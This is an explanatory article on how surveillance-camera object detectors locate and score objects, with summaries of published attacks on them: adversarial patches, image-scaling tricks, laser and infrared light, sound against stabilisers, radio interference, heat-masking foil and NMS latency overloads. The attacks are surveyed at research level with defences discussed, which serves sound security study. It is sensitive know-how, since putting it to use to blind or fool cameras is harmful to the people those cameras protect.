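# How camera AI finds, outlines and scores objects, and where its decisions can be manipulated

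## How a camera turns a scene into labelled boxes

Object detection is the part of computer vision that locates and names things in a picture. An object detector takes in an image and returns a list of detections. Each has a box around one object, a class name such as "person" or "dog", and a confidence score from 0 to 1, which the system uses to rank the detection and accept or reject it. An AI camera runs a detector many times a second, either on the camera or on a nearby server, and acts on the list, for example by starting a recording, counting cars or alerting a guard.

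A detector learns what a dog looks like from a large collection of photographs on which people have drawn boxes, not from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the detector's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until its boxes land close to the human ones. Ultralytics, the company behind the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, lists 2.4 million weights for its smallest current model, YOLO26n, and 55.7 million for its largest, YOLO26x. Training also fixes the list of classes the detector can report. The standard versions of both models were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Its 80 classes include dogs and people but not faces or cardboard boxes, so a camera that has to report either of those needs a detector with different training.

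### Detection and its neighbours

Take a camera over a doorway. One frame, 640 pixels wide and 640 high, shows a dog, a cardboard box and a face.

An image classifier gives one label for the whole picture, probably "dog", without locating the dog or labelling the box or the face. An object detector with the right class list draws a labelled rectangle around each of the three. A segmentation model marks which pixels belong to each object, so the dog gets an outline that follows its shape (its mask) instead of a rectangle that also includes much of the doorstep. Face detection is object detection with a single class, and it establishes only that there is a face at certain coordinates. Many cameras detect faces without the separate step of face recognition, which compares the cropped face with stored faces of known people and returns a name or "no match".

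Early security research mostly attacked classifiers, which have only one answer to corrupt. A detector exposes three: whether an object exists, where it is and what it is (Chow, Liu and colleagues, *TOG*, 2020). Detection is also more complex than classification, partly because the number of outputs varies and overlapping boxes have to be cleaned up after the network runs (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, *LipSSD*, 2026).

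### From light to alert

Light from the doorway passes through the lens and falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells that produces a grid of raw brightness readings. The camera's image processor turns those readings into a picture by filling in colour, reducing noise, balancing bright and dark areas and often straightening the curved lines that wide lenses produce. These choices affect every later step. Axis, a Swedish maker of network cameras, recommends in its Object Analytics software manual that installers turn on distortion correction where the camera has it. It also warns that fog, direct light or a noisy image can delay or prevent detections.

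The software then resizes the picture to fit the detector. A detector takes input of a set size, 640 by 640 pixels by default in Ultralytics' software, and a camera's picture rarely has that shape. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is shrunk by a factor of three to 640 by 360, which loses detail, and the software fills the remaining 280 rows with blank bars. Axis gives 4% of the image height as the smallest person its software can detect in perfect conditions, and recommends at least 8%. On a 1,080-row frame, 4% is 43 pixels; in a detector with a 640-pixel input, the same person would be 14 pixels tall. The doorway frame is already the right size, so it stays unchanged. It consists of 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

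That block of numbers enters the backbone, the early and middle layers of the network. The backbone outputs features, which are grids of numbers with high values where the picture contains some pattern, perhaps an edge, a patch of fur or a pair of ears. The grids come in several sizes (six in the detector that Lébé and colleagues tested), so that some suit large objects and others small ones. The last layers of the network, called the head, then turn the features into candidate boxes. In YOLOv3, the older model that Chow and colleagues attacked, each candidate consists of a centre, a width and height, a probability that the box contains any object, and one probability for each class. There are always far more candidates than objects, and several may overlap almost completely around the dog.

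Two filters reduce the number of candidate boxes. The confidence threshold discards boxes that score below a set value, 0.25 by default in Ultralytics' software. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting others that overlap it too much. In the doorway example, ideally three boxes remain. Ultralytics' format stores each box as a row of six numbers: four for the corners, one for the score and one for the class. Some newer detectors can skip NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two heads, one of which is trained to produce a single box per object.

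The steps so far process each frame separately. Tracking links the frames by giving each box an identity number that carries over from one frame to the next, so that the dog in both frames counts as one dog. The alert logic then compares these tracks with the owner's rules. In the Axis software, the owner draws an area or a line on the picture and chooses people or vehicles. The software triggers an action when a person's feet or a vehicle's centre enters the area or crosses the line. The object must also move within the scene for at least two seconds, or about 60 frames at 30 frames a second. The software has no separate class for dogs, though its manual lists human-size animals among the causes of false alarms.

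Those two seconds change what counts as a successful attack. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the tracker recovers the identity afterwards, so tests on single frames are weak evidence about surveillance. But an error in the tracker can last much longer than a missed box.

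### How good is a box?

Coordinates count pixels from the top left corner of the frame, first across and then down. The dog's true box, which a person drew, has corners (110, 200) and (310, 400). The detector returns box A, with corners (100, 200) and (300, 400). It has the right size and the right height but sits ten pixels too far to the left. Intersection over union (IoU) puts a number on the fit by dividing the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together:

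- Each box covers 200 × 200 = 40,000 pixels.
- They share the strip from 110 to 300 across, which is 190 × 200 = 38,000 pixels.
- Together they cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 38,000 = 42,000 pixels.
- IoU = 38,000 / 42,000 = 0.90.

The score runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The usual pass mark of 0.5 is generous enough that a box the same size as the dog's could be 66 pixels off to one side, a third of the dog's width, and still pass.

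A pass mark makes it possible to count errors. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) defines a true positive as a detection that has the right class, overlaps a real object well enough, and is the first to be matched to that object. Any other detection is a false positive, or false alarm. A real object with no matching detection is a false negative, or miss. Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics* notes that detection has no true negatives. There is no sensible way to count all the places where the detector correctly drew nothing. A claim that a camera is "98% accurate" is therefore meaningless without further explanation.

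Average precision (AP) is the standard substitute. It is calculated from precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a test set contains four dogs and a detector returns five "dog" boxes. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the COCO procedure, which ranks the boxes by score and matches them to the real dogs in that order.

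| Rank | Score | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | false alarm | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | false alarm | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, with precision at each recall level set to the highest value at that level or beyond. Here, precision is 1.00 over the first half of the recall range, 0.75 over the next quarter, and 0 over the last quarter because the detector never finds the fourth dog. So AP = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.69. The false alarm at rank 3 lowers AP by about 0.06, but the one at the bottom has no effect because it comes after the last correct box.

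The pass mark makes the score depend on how well each box fits. COCO's headline figure averages AP over all classes and over ten pass marks from 0.50 to 0.95. Box A, with an overlap of 0.90, passes all but the strictest. The YOLO26 models score from 40.9% to 57.5% on this measure, and Ultralytics says skipping NMS lowers the score by less than one percentage point.

AP can miss changes that matter for security because it depends on the order of the scores and hardly at all on their size. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) also criticises AP for giving no guidance on which confidence threshold to use. Ultralytics computes AP with the threshold at 0.001, where only about 4% of YOLO26n's boxes on COCO are correct. At 0.25, about 73% are correct, but the model's AP drops from 0.402 to 0.336 because the higher threshold also removes correct detections. If a change to the scene cut every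 score by a third, the ranking would stay the same and the AP measured at 0.001 would barely change. But a dog that scored 0.30 would now score 0.20, and a camera with its threshold at 0.25 would no longer report it.

### What an attacker may be able to touch

Someone who wants the camera to give a wrong answer has five places to work:

- The scene. The attacker puts up a printed pattern, wears it or projects it, and the camera photographs it like anything else. An adversarial patch is a pattern of this kind that an optimisation procedure has designed to make a model err.
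- The image data. Here the attacker alters the finished picture on its way to the detector. The change (an adversarial perturbation) can cover every pixel and still be too faint for a person to notice.
- The training data. Altered pictures or labels can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view.
- The stored weights. The attacker edits the model file, or flips single bits of it in memory.
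- The device software. This includes the firmware, the software built into the camera. An intruder who controls it has no need to fool the detector and can simply rewrite its output.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks differently. Its category of "testing data control" does not separate changes to the physical scene from changes to the digital image, and it leaves attacks on the platform a model runs on to ordinary cybersecurity. Neither choice suits a camera very well. A printed pattern has to remain effective despite the weather, the lens and the image processor, while pixels altered directly in the image bypass all three. The platform is also a small computer that may be mounted on an outside wall, where someone could tamper with it.

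An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely. In a gray-box attack, they know part of it, such as its design but not its weights. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it and can at most submit pictures and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test.

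### Four ways to be wrong

Whatever their access, attackers want one of four outcomes: the dog vanishes from the list, a person who is not there appears on the empty step, the dog is listed as a "cardboard box", or the list is correct but arrives too late to be useful. Chow and colleagues named the first three vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling, and *ODPure* (2026) describes the same three for detectors with a backdoor.

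The four attacks are not equally easy. In 2020, Chow and colleagues altered pixels directly, with full knowledge of a YOLOv3 model, and every attack worked. The model's mean AP on an older public test set fell from 83.4% to 0.3% under the vanishing attack, to 1.4% under fabrication and to below 5% under mislabelling. No pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range. This was the easiest kind of access for an attacker, and the models are now several generations old. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a more limited attack, a printable patch on the hull of an uncrewed boat. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the patch hid the boat from a small YOLO detector in only 6 of 33 images and from a large one in 8 of 35. It never changed a hostile label to a harmless one in 420 attempts. The image counts are small, but a gap that wide between hiding and relabelling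 is probably real. A plausible reason is that hiding an object only requires its score to fall below the threshold, whereas relabelling also requires one particular wrong class to rise above it.

An attacker can delay a camera's output by overloading the clean-up stage, non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS compares candidate boxes with one another, so its work can grow with roughly the square of their number. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack, Groundswell, raised the number of candidates in a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000 and the time per frame from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so a camera under this attack falls behind. However, the same setting also lost 82% of the original detections, which makes the attack obvious. A gentler setting kept 64% of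 them but took 24.0 milliseconds, which is within the limit. The amount of spare time per frame depends on the chip. Ultralytics times YOLO26n at 1.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card and 38.9 on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for 30 frames a second even without an attack.

### Which access reaches which step

An attack on an early step can cause damage at a later one. Gu and colleagues report that researchers have overloaded NMS through altered pictures, printed objects, poisoned training data and flipped bits. None of these methods changes the NMS code. In the table, "direct" means the attacker changes the step's input or how the step works. "Carried over" means the step runs as designed on input corrupted at an earlier step, so the attacker's change has to survive the steps in between. Only the device software gives direct access to every step.

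| Step | Scene | Image data | Training data | Stored weights | Device software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | direct | – | – | – | direct (sensor settings) |
| Image processing | carried over | – | – | – | direct |
| Resizing | carried over | direct | – | – | direct |
| Backbone | carried over | carried over | direct | direct | direct |
| Head | carried over | carried over | direct | direct | direct |
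| Confidence threshold | carried over | carried over | carried over | carried over | direct |
| Duplicate removal | carried over | carried over | carried over | carried over | direct |
| Tracking | carried over | carried over | carried over | carried over | direct |
| Alert | carried over | carried over | carried over | carried over | direct |

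## Lens, sensor and image processing

Before a picture reaches the backbone, the camera gathers light for a fraction of a second, estimates two thirds of the colour values and discards most of the pixels. An attacker can interfere with each of these steps, often without knowing which detector runs afterwards.

### From light to pixels

Each cell of the sensor builds up electric charge while light falls on it. The exposure time is the period during which that charge counts towards the picture, and the camera automatically shortens it in bright light. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) found in *They See Me Rollin'* that an Axis dome camera used an exposure of 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one. Exposures at night are far longer, so moving people blur.

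Most cameras have CMOS sensors, which are cheap and usually have a rolling shutter. The sensor exposes and reads its rows one after another, from top to bottom. Köhler and colleagues estimated that the Axis sensor has 2,160 rows, of which 1,080 appear in the video. At 25 frames a second, successive rows start 1 / (25 × 2,160) seconds, or 18.5 microseconds, apart, so the visible picture takes about 20 milliseconds to scan. This delay makes a fast car look slanted and a rapidly flickering lamp leave horizontal bands. A global shutter avoids both effects by exposing every row at once, but it costs more.

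To record colour, the sensor needs a filter that lets red, green or blue light into each cell. The filter usually follows the Bayer pattern, a repeating block of one red, one blue and two green. Each cell therefore supplies only one of the three values its pixel needs. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) first subtracts a baseline, because cells give a small reading even in darkness. Many sensors measure this baseline with optically black pixels, which are ordinary cells under a light-proof cover (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*). The ISP then estimates each pixel's two missing values from neighbouring cells.

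A 4K frame (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) is 25 megabytes uncompressed, so sending 30 a second would need a link of about 6 gigabits a second. Networked cameras therefore compress their video, commonly with the H.264 standard. Compression discards fine detail. A detector inside the camera can use the picture before this loss, but one on a server usually has to use the compressed video. Kalbo, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) note in *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* that an intruder on the network may freeze or loop the video.

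### What resizing does to a distant face

Fitting a 4K frame into a 640-pixel input shrinks it by a factor of six in each direction. The 8,294,400 pixels become 230,400, or one for every 36. The table shows the effect for a lens with a 90-degree horizontal view, a face 16 centimetres wide and a person 1.7 metres tall.

| Distance | Face width, 4K frame | Face width, detector input | Person's height, detector input |
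|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 123 pixels | 20 pixels | 218 pixels |
| 5 m | 61 pixels | 10 pixels | 109 pixels |
| 10 m | 31 pixels | 5 pixels | 54 pixels |
| 20 m | 15 pixels | 3 pixels | 27 pixels |

At 10 metres, a person is still almost four times as tall as Axis's 14-pixel minimum, but the face is five pixels wide, too few to show eyes and a mouth clearly. The AI can therefore confidently detect a person but no face in the same frame. Enlarging the small picture does not restore the detail.

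One remedy is to cut the 4K frame into 640-pixel tiles, but that takes 24 of them. Even on a data-centre card, where YOLO26n takes 1.7 milliseconds per image, 24 tiles take 41 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames. Finding people in the downscaled frame and then looking for faces in the matching parts of the original takes less computation.

### Pictures that change when resized

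The simplest resizing method, nearest-neighbour, keeps only one pixel from each block of 36. Someone who alters just those pixels controls the entire small picture while changing less than 3% of the large one. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gave an early account of this image-scaling attack. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) treats it as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for a slight change to a source picture that makes the resized result match a chosen target. The network can then receive a cat when a person looking at the original sees a dog. Bilinear interpolation, another common method, is often little better, since many versions blend only four of the 36 pixels.

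Averaging the whole block removes most of the attacker's influence over the scaled image. If an attacker sets the sampled pixel to 20 in a block of 36 grey pixels with the value 200, nearest-neighbour scaling returns 20, while area scaling, which averages the block, returns (35 × 200 + 20) / 36 = 195. To bring that average down to 20, the attacker would have to darken the whole block, and anyone looking at the picture would notice. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) tested a similar remedy, antialiasing. With antialiasing on, one classifier's accuracy on the visible image was 82.1% for attacked pictures and 85.0% for clean ones.

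An image-scaling attack requires access to the digital picture before it is resized, and the attacker must know the resizing method and the input size. This is easy when a service accepts uploaded photographs and much harder on a live camera. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) moves the attack back to the camera's imaging pipeline, where the altered pixels must also remain effective after ISP processing. Most published examples replace a whole picture to fool a classifier. However, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) also considers changes to a limited area, which would suit an attack on a detector because one object could vanish from an otherwise normal scene. A camera maker can largely prevent both kinds of attack by choosing a better resizing method.

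### Covered, blurred and turned cameras

Anyone who can reach a camera can spray the lens, knock it out of focus or point it at a wall. Dust, foliage and strong winds have similar effects. Most detection methods compare some property of the current picture with its expected value and raise an alarm if the difference is too large, according to *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023). Covering the lens narrows the range of brightness values, poor focus weakens edges, and turning the camera shifts them. Switching off a light changes the brightness too, and a passing lorry blocks the view, so both can cause false alarms. Many systems gradually update the expected values to follow the daylight, so an attacker who changes the picture slowly enough might avoid detection.

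In *Poster*, a short paper on outdoor cameras, Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026) compared two methods for detecting blurred, rotated or obstructed still images. Still images lack the continuous frames that help with detection in video. They collected 3,600 images over ten days with a Raspberry Pi computer and camera: 1,800 normal, 600 blurred, 600 rotated and 600 obstructed. The first method uses fixed rules to match distinctive points in a new image against eight normal reference images, then check sharpness, contrast and rotation. The second is a neural network trained on 2,400 images, half of them abnormal.

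| Result on 1,200 test images, half of them abnormal | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.50% | 99.75% |
| Precision | 90.36% | 99.83% |
| Recall | 90.66% | 99.66% |
| Size | 8.77 KB | 37.8 MB |
| Time per image | 0.07 s | 0.02 s |

These percentages imply that the rules missed about 56 of the 600 abnormal images and raised about 58 false alarms on the 600 normal ones. On a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes, that would be about 14 false alarms a day. The network missed two abnormal images and raised one false alarm, but its training and test images came from the same short collection. If the camera were repositioned, the network would need a new set of faulty images, while the rules would need only new reference images. However, the rules accept a matching image as normal if it has rotated by less than 50 degrees.

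### Strong, flickering and infrared light

A strong light can blind a camera from anywhere with a clear line of sight to it. In bright surroundings, the light may wipe out only part of the picture, and the sudden change makes the attack detectable. Köhler and colleagues compared successive frames, with the alarm threshold set to give no false alarms, and detected every simulated blinding attack but only 6.55% of attacks that exploited the rolling shutter.

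The rolling-shutter attack switches a laser on and off within a frame. Each flash brightens only the rows that are collecting light at that moment. If the exposure is 200 microseconds and rows start 18.5 microseconds apart, a 533-microsecond flash affects (200 + 533) / 18.5 ≈ 40 rows. Many narrow bands hid more objects than one wide band with the same total light, probably because they break up the fine detail that detectors depend on.

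The team produced such bands in all seven rolling-shutter cameras it tried, including the Axis model and a Google Nest, but not in a camera with a global shutter. The evidence on detection is less direct because the team laid recorded bands over driving and surveillance videos. At the cloudy-day exposure, the most damaging flash rate hid 82% of objects from SSD, a fast detector, and 51% from Faster R-CNN, a slower one. Both models are now old. The attacker could not choose which object to hide, since that requires knowing exactly when the camera reads each row.

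A second camera helps only if the system can work out which camera to trust. Köhler and colleagues added a small branch to the detector's first layer, which recognised attacked frames with 98.8% to 99.6% accuracy and raised the average computing time by less than 1.5%. They trained and tested it on bands from a single camera model.

An attacker can also shine light on the scene instead of the lens. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) lit a sign with an LED that flickered too fast for people to see. In outdoor tests with a real car camera, the system misread the sign in up to 94% of frames. They could also choose which wrong answer the system gave, with up to 97% success, but only by clipping a sensor to the camera's power wire. The flicker fooled the classifier that read the sign but hardly affected the detector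 that located it, so the study is poor evidence that flickering light could hide a person.

People cannot see near-infrared light, but a camera sensor without an infrared filter can detect it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that projects infrared patterns onto traffic signs with equipment costing less than $50. Success rates reached 100% in some real-world conditions, and the attack also worked on a camera in a moving car. A fixed infrared filter would block the light, but security cameras that use infrared lamps to film in the dark need to detect it. The paper's alternative, software that looks for infrared patterns on signs, achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 99%. *TwinIR* (2026) also used invisible light, at 3 to 10 metres from its targets, but it concerns software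 that builds road maps, not object detectors.

### Sound against stabilisers

Image stabilisers move the lens, the image sensor or the whole camera to cancel shaking, or correct the picture in software. Many rely on tiny motion sensors that contain a mass on springs. Sound at the right frequency makes the mass vibrate, and the stabiliser corrects for camera movement that did not happen.

The vibration can be very fast and still appear slow in the motion sensor's readings. Suppose the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second while its mass vibrates 20,002 times a second. The mass completes 20.002 cycles between readings, and because only the extra 0.002 of a cycle shows up, the readings trace a wobble of 2 cycles a second. The stabiliser compensates for this false wobble and blurs a picture that would otherwise be sharp.

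*Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect on a detector using software-generated blur. Slight blur lowered a car's score from 0.997 to 0.919, and medium blur made the detector miss it. The detector labelled another blurred car a "person" with a score of 0.969. A real attack requires a camera of the same model to study and a speaker close to the target or attached to it. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate of this earlier work at nearly 100%, but notes that its ultrasonic signals fade quickly in air.

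A test of lower, audible frequencies used a webcam without a stabiliser to film 100 pictures on a monitor. In two frequency bands, YOLO11's detection rate fell by almost 10%. The paper suggests that low-frequency sound could work at long range, but the webcam in the test was bolted to the speaker. The threat to a fixed security camera with no stabiliser looks small.

Drone cameras are more exposed because they hang in a gimbal, a motorised mount that steadies them. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to make a gimbal drift until the drone's tracker lost its target or switched to someone else. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of real tests, some of them in flight. It works most reliably with a sound source attached to the drone, and the attacker needs an identical gimbal to study beforehand. Comparing the motion sensor's readings with movement in the picture might reveal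 the attack, since false readings should make the two disagree.

### Radio interference with the sensor

The cable between sensor and processor can act as an antenna and pick up interference. If the interference destroys one row of readings, the rows below may move up by one. The Bayer pattern alternates from row to row, so the ISP assigns the shifted readings to the wrong colours and produces bright strips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such colour errors survive the ISP and mislead current detectors (*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2025).

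The 2026 study of optically black pixels reproduced the interference on four real sensors. The attack required no contact, but the antenna had to be very close, as the strips had disappeared at 20 centimetres. Light cannot reach the black pixels, so a sudden spread in their readings points to interference. The standard deviation of these readings rose on average from 1.5 to 40.4 during an attack. Using this change to detect attacks scored 0.980 to 0.996, depending on the sensor, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, Zhang and colleagues imitated black pixels by covering the sensor, because most commercial sensors do not let users read the real ones.

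Changing the type of sensor may replace one weakness with another. CCD sensors, an older and more expensive type, expose the whole frame at once, which avoids rolling-shutter attacks. But Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* reports that researchers at Zhejiang University used radio interference to insert chosen images into the pictures of 15 commercial CCD cameras.

### Heat patterns and thermal cameras

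A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so a printed pattern made for ordinary cameras has little effect on it. Materials such as aluminium foil radiate less heat than skin or cloth at the same temperature, so they look colder. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested patterns of foil and insulating tape on people, at 2 to 8 metres in the main tests. The patterns hid them from a thermal detector in 94% of cases indoors, 82% in open country and 53% in a city, where warm and cold buildings clutter the background.

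The team also built a panel of 24 elements that switches between patterns electrically. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for switchable patches, but the panel reached 82% in open country and 56% in a city, barely better than the general-purpose foil pattern. The detector made a much larger difference. In digital tests, the pattern succeeded 81% of the time against YOLOv5 and 24% against the newer YOLOv8. Adding an ordinary camera beside the thermal one would also make the attack harder, because the pattern hides the person only in long-wave infrared, not in visible light.

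## Edges, outlines and masks

After resizing, the picture enters the backbone, which produces a mix of features, including edges, colours, textures and parts of objects. The head works from all of them. Most modern detectors have no step that traces an outline around each object and scores it. If a camera displays an outline, it comes from a mask head, an extra set of layers that produces a mask for each object.

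### An edge in numbers

An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply. A filter finds edges by multiplying a small block of pixels by a grid of weights and adding up the results. The Sobel filter, a classic example, has three rows of weights. Here it sits on a patch that is bright above and dark below:

| Filter weights | Pixel brightness | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 |
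| 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| −1, −2, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The total is 40. On a uniform patch of brightness 10, the bottom row contributes −40 and the total is 0. Adding 100 to every pixel in the first patch leaves the total at 40, because the filter measures only differences in brightness. The result also depends on the weights. If a fault turned the −2 into +2, a blank wall of brightness 10 would also give 40.

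This version responds to horizontal edges, and a copy rotated 90 degrees responds to vertical ones. Together they give the strength and direction of an edge at any angle. If they return 40 and 30 at the same pixel, the edge strength there is √(40² + 30²) = 50.

In 1986, John Canny published a method that turns such numbers into thin lines. It first blurs the picture slightly to suppress noise, then calculates the strength and direction of the edge at every pixel. Next, it thins each line by keeping only the pixels that are stronger than their neighbours on either side of the edge. This is called non-maximum suppression, the same name as the separate step that removes duplicate boxes. Finally, it applies two thresholds. If these are 50 and 100, a pixel of strength 120 counts as an edge and one of strength 30 does not. A pixel of strength 70 counts only if it connects to a strong one, directly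 or through other pixels between the two thresholds.

The result looks like a line drawing, but it doesn't identify any objects. In the doorway, the dog's outline, the printing on the cardboard box and a shadow on the step all produce lines, while a brown dog in front of a brown door may produce hardly any. A further step has to group the lines that belong together.

### Contrast and contours before deep learning

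In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a fast face detector from differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. One typical feature compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows 162,336 such features, so training selected the useful ones and arranged them in stages. The first stage used only two features and rejected about 60% of windows without a face, while losing almost no real faces. These early rejections let a 700 MHz computer process 15 small frames a second. The method needed upright faces looking straight at the camera. In principle, make-up that reversed a few of the contrasts could make it miss a face.

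Edge Boxes, which Lawrence Zitnick and Piotr Dollár published in 2014, comes closer to the popular picture. It grouped edge pixels into contours and gave a box a high score if many contours lay wholly inside it. Contours that crossed the border did not count, since they probably belonged to something larger. A correction for size kept large boxes from scoring high just because they enclosed more contours. A high score meant only that the box probably held some object, and a separate classifier had to name it.

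### Filters learned from photographs

A modern backbone also multiplies and adds, but training sets the weights. Its first layer usually ends up with filters much like Sobel's, at many angles, and others that respond to colour contrasts. Later layers apply the same arithmetic to the outputs of earlier ones.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced this process in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One early layer contains units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each unit responding to a different angle. Each unit takes input from detectors for smaller curves in the layers before it. Its weights are positive for small curves that lie along the large one and negative for those that bend the opposite way.

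Deeper in the network, units for fur, eyes and snouts feed into units for dog heads. The network handles left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways that suppress each other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. The arrangement of the parts also matters, because units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

The evidence for curve detectors is unusually good. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand by whether they contained a suitable curve, and one unit's strong responses closely matched his labels. Drawn curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average, and colour and brightness made little difference. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one,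 which would be hard to achieve with a wrong account of how the units work.

In the same tests, barely visible changes in a curve's angle or bend could shift a unit's response by several standard deviations. Adversarial perturbations exploit this kind of sensitivity, which appears here only a few layers into the network.

Many units are also hard to label simply. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into simpler components, to separate some of these mixed units. It also found curve detectors that fill gaps in the original family. Olah and colleagues saw similar curve units in three other classifiers but called their evidence for universal features anecdotal. All this work concerns classifiers, but many object detectors start from a classifier's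 backbone, so their early layers are probably similar. It is less clear how much of the account of dog heads applies to these detectors.

### How a mask head draws an outline

Some older systems proposed outlined segments first and classified them afterwards. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) describes that order as slower and less accurate. Its model extends Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes candidate boxes and then classifies and adjusts each one. Mask R-CNN adds a mask as a third output, alongside the class and the box.

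When the model runs, it produces masks only after the detector has scored its candidate boxes, removed duplicates and passed the 100 best to the mask head. For each box, the head can produce one small mask per class, and the software keeps the one for the class the detector chose. If the mask is 28 cells wide and the dog's box is 200 pixels wide, each cell covers about seven pixels of the box's width. The software stretches this grid to fit the box and marks every pixel with a value above 0.5 as dog. Producing the masks adds about 20% to the running time.

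Small errors of position matter more for masks than for class names. The feature grid may have one cell for every 16 pixels, so the right edge of the dog's box, at pixel 310, falls at 310 / 16 = 19.375. Faster R-CNN rounded such numbers, and rounding to 19 moves the edge six pixels left, to pixel 304. Mask R-CNN keeps the fraction and blends the neighbouring cells, which improved mask accuracy by a relative 10% to 50%.

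Ultralytics' YOLO segmentation models use a method that needs less computation. They produce a shared set of rough masks for the whole picture, typically 32, and one weight per mask for each box. The software multiplies each mask by its weight, adds the results and crops the sum to the box. Suppose there were only two masks and the dog's weights were 1 and −2. A pixel with the values 3 and 1 would get 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so it would belong to the dog. A pixel with the values 1 and 2 would get 1 − 4 = −3, which is negative, so it would not.

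In both designs, the class and confidence score do not depend on the finished mask, so an attack that spoils only the outline can leave the detection and any alert intact. An attack that removes the box also removes the outline.

### The nearest thing to an outline score

A confident "dog" can come with a poor outline, because the confidence score does not measure how well the mask fits. Mask Scoring R-CNN, from 2019, added a small network that predicts the fit. The target is IoU, calculated on the pixels of the masks instead of the areas of boxes. Suppose the real dog covers 24,000 pixels, the mask covers 22,000 and they share 20,000:

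- Together they cover 24,000 + 22,000 − 20,000 = 26,000 pixels.
- IoU = 20,000 / 26,000 = 0.77.

In training, the network learns to predict this number from examples with human outlines. On a live camera there is no human outline to compare with, so the predicted fit is an estimate and can be wrong. Mask Scoring R-CNN multiplies the predicted fit by the class score. A dog with a class score of 0.90 and a predicted fit of 0.77 gets a final score of 0.69.

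Meta's Segment Anything (2023) also predicts the quality of its masks. It works from a hint, such as a click or a box. A click on the dog's collar could mean the collar, the head or the whole animal, so the model returns three masks, each with a predicted IoU. A score of 0.95 means that the mask probably follows the edge of something closely. It doesn't identify what was outlined, because the 2023 version attaches no class names.

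### Shape or texture?

Knowing which features a network contains does not show which ones determine its answers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and networks relied on shape or texture, using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a common convolutional network (one built from sliding filters), did so only 22.1% of the time.

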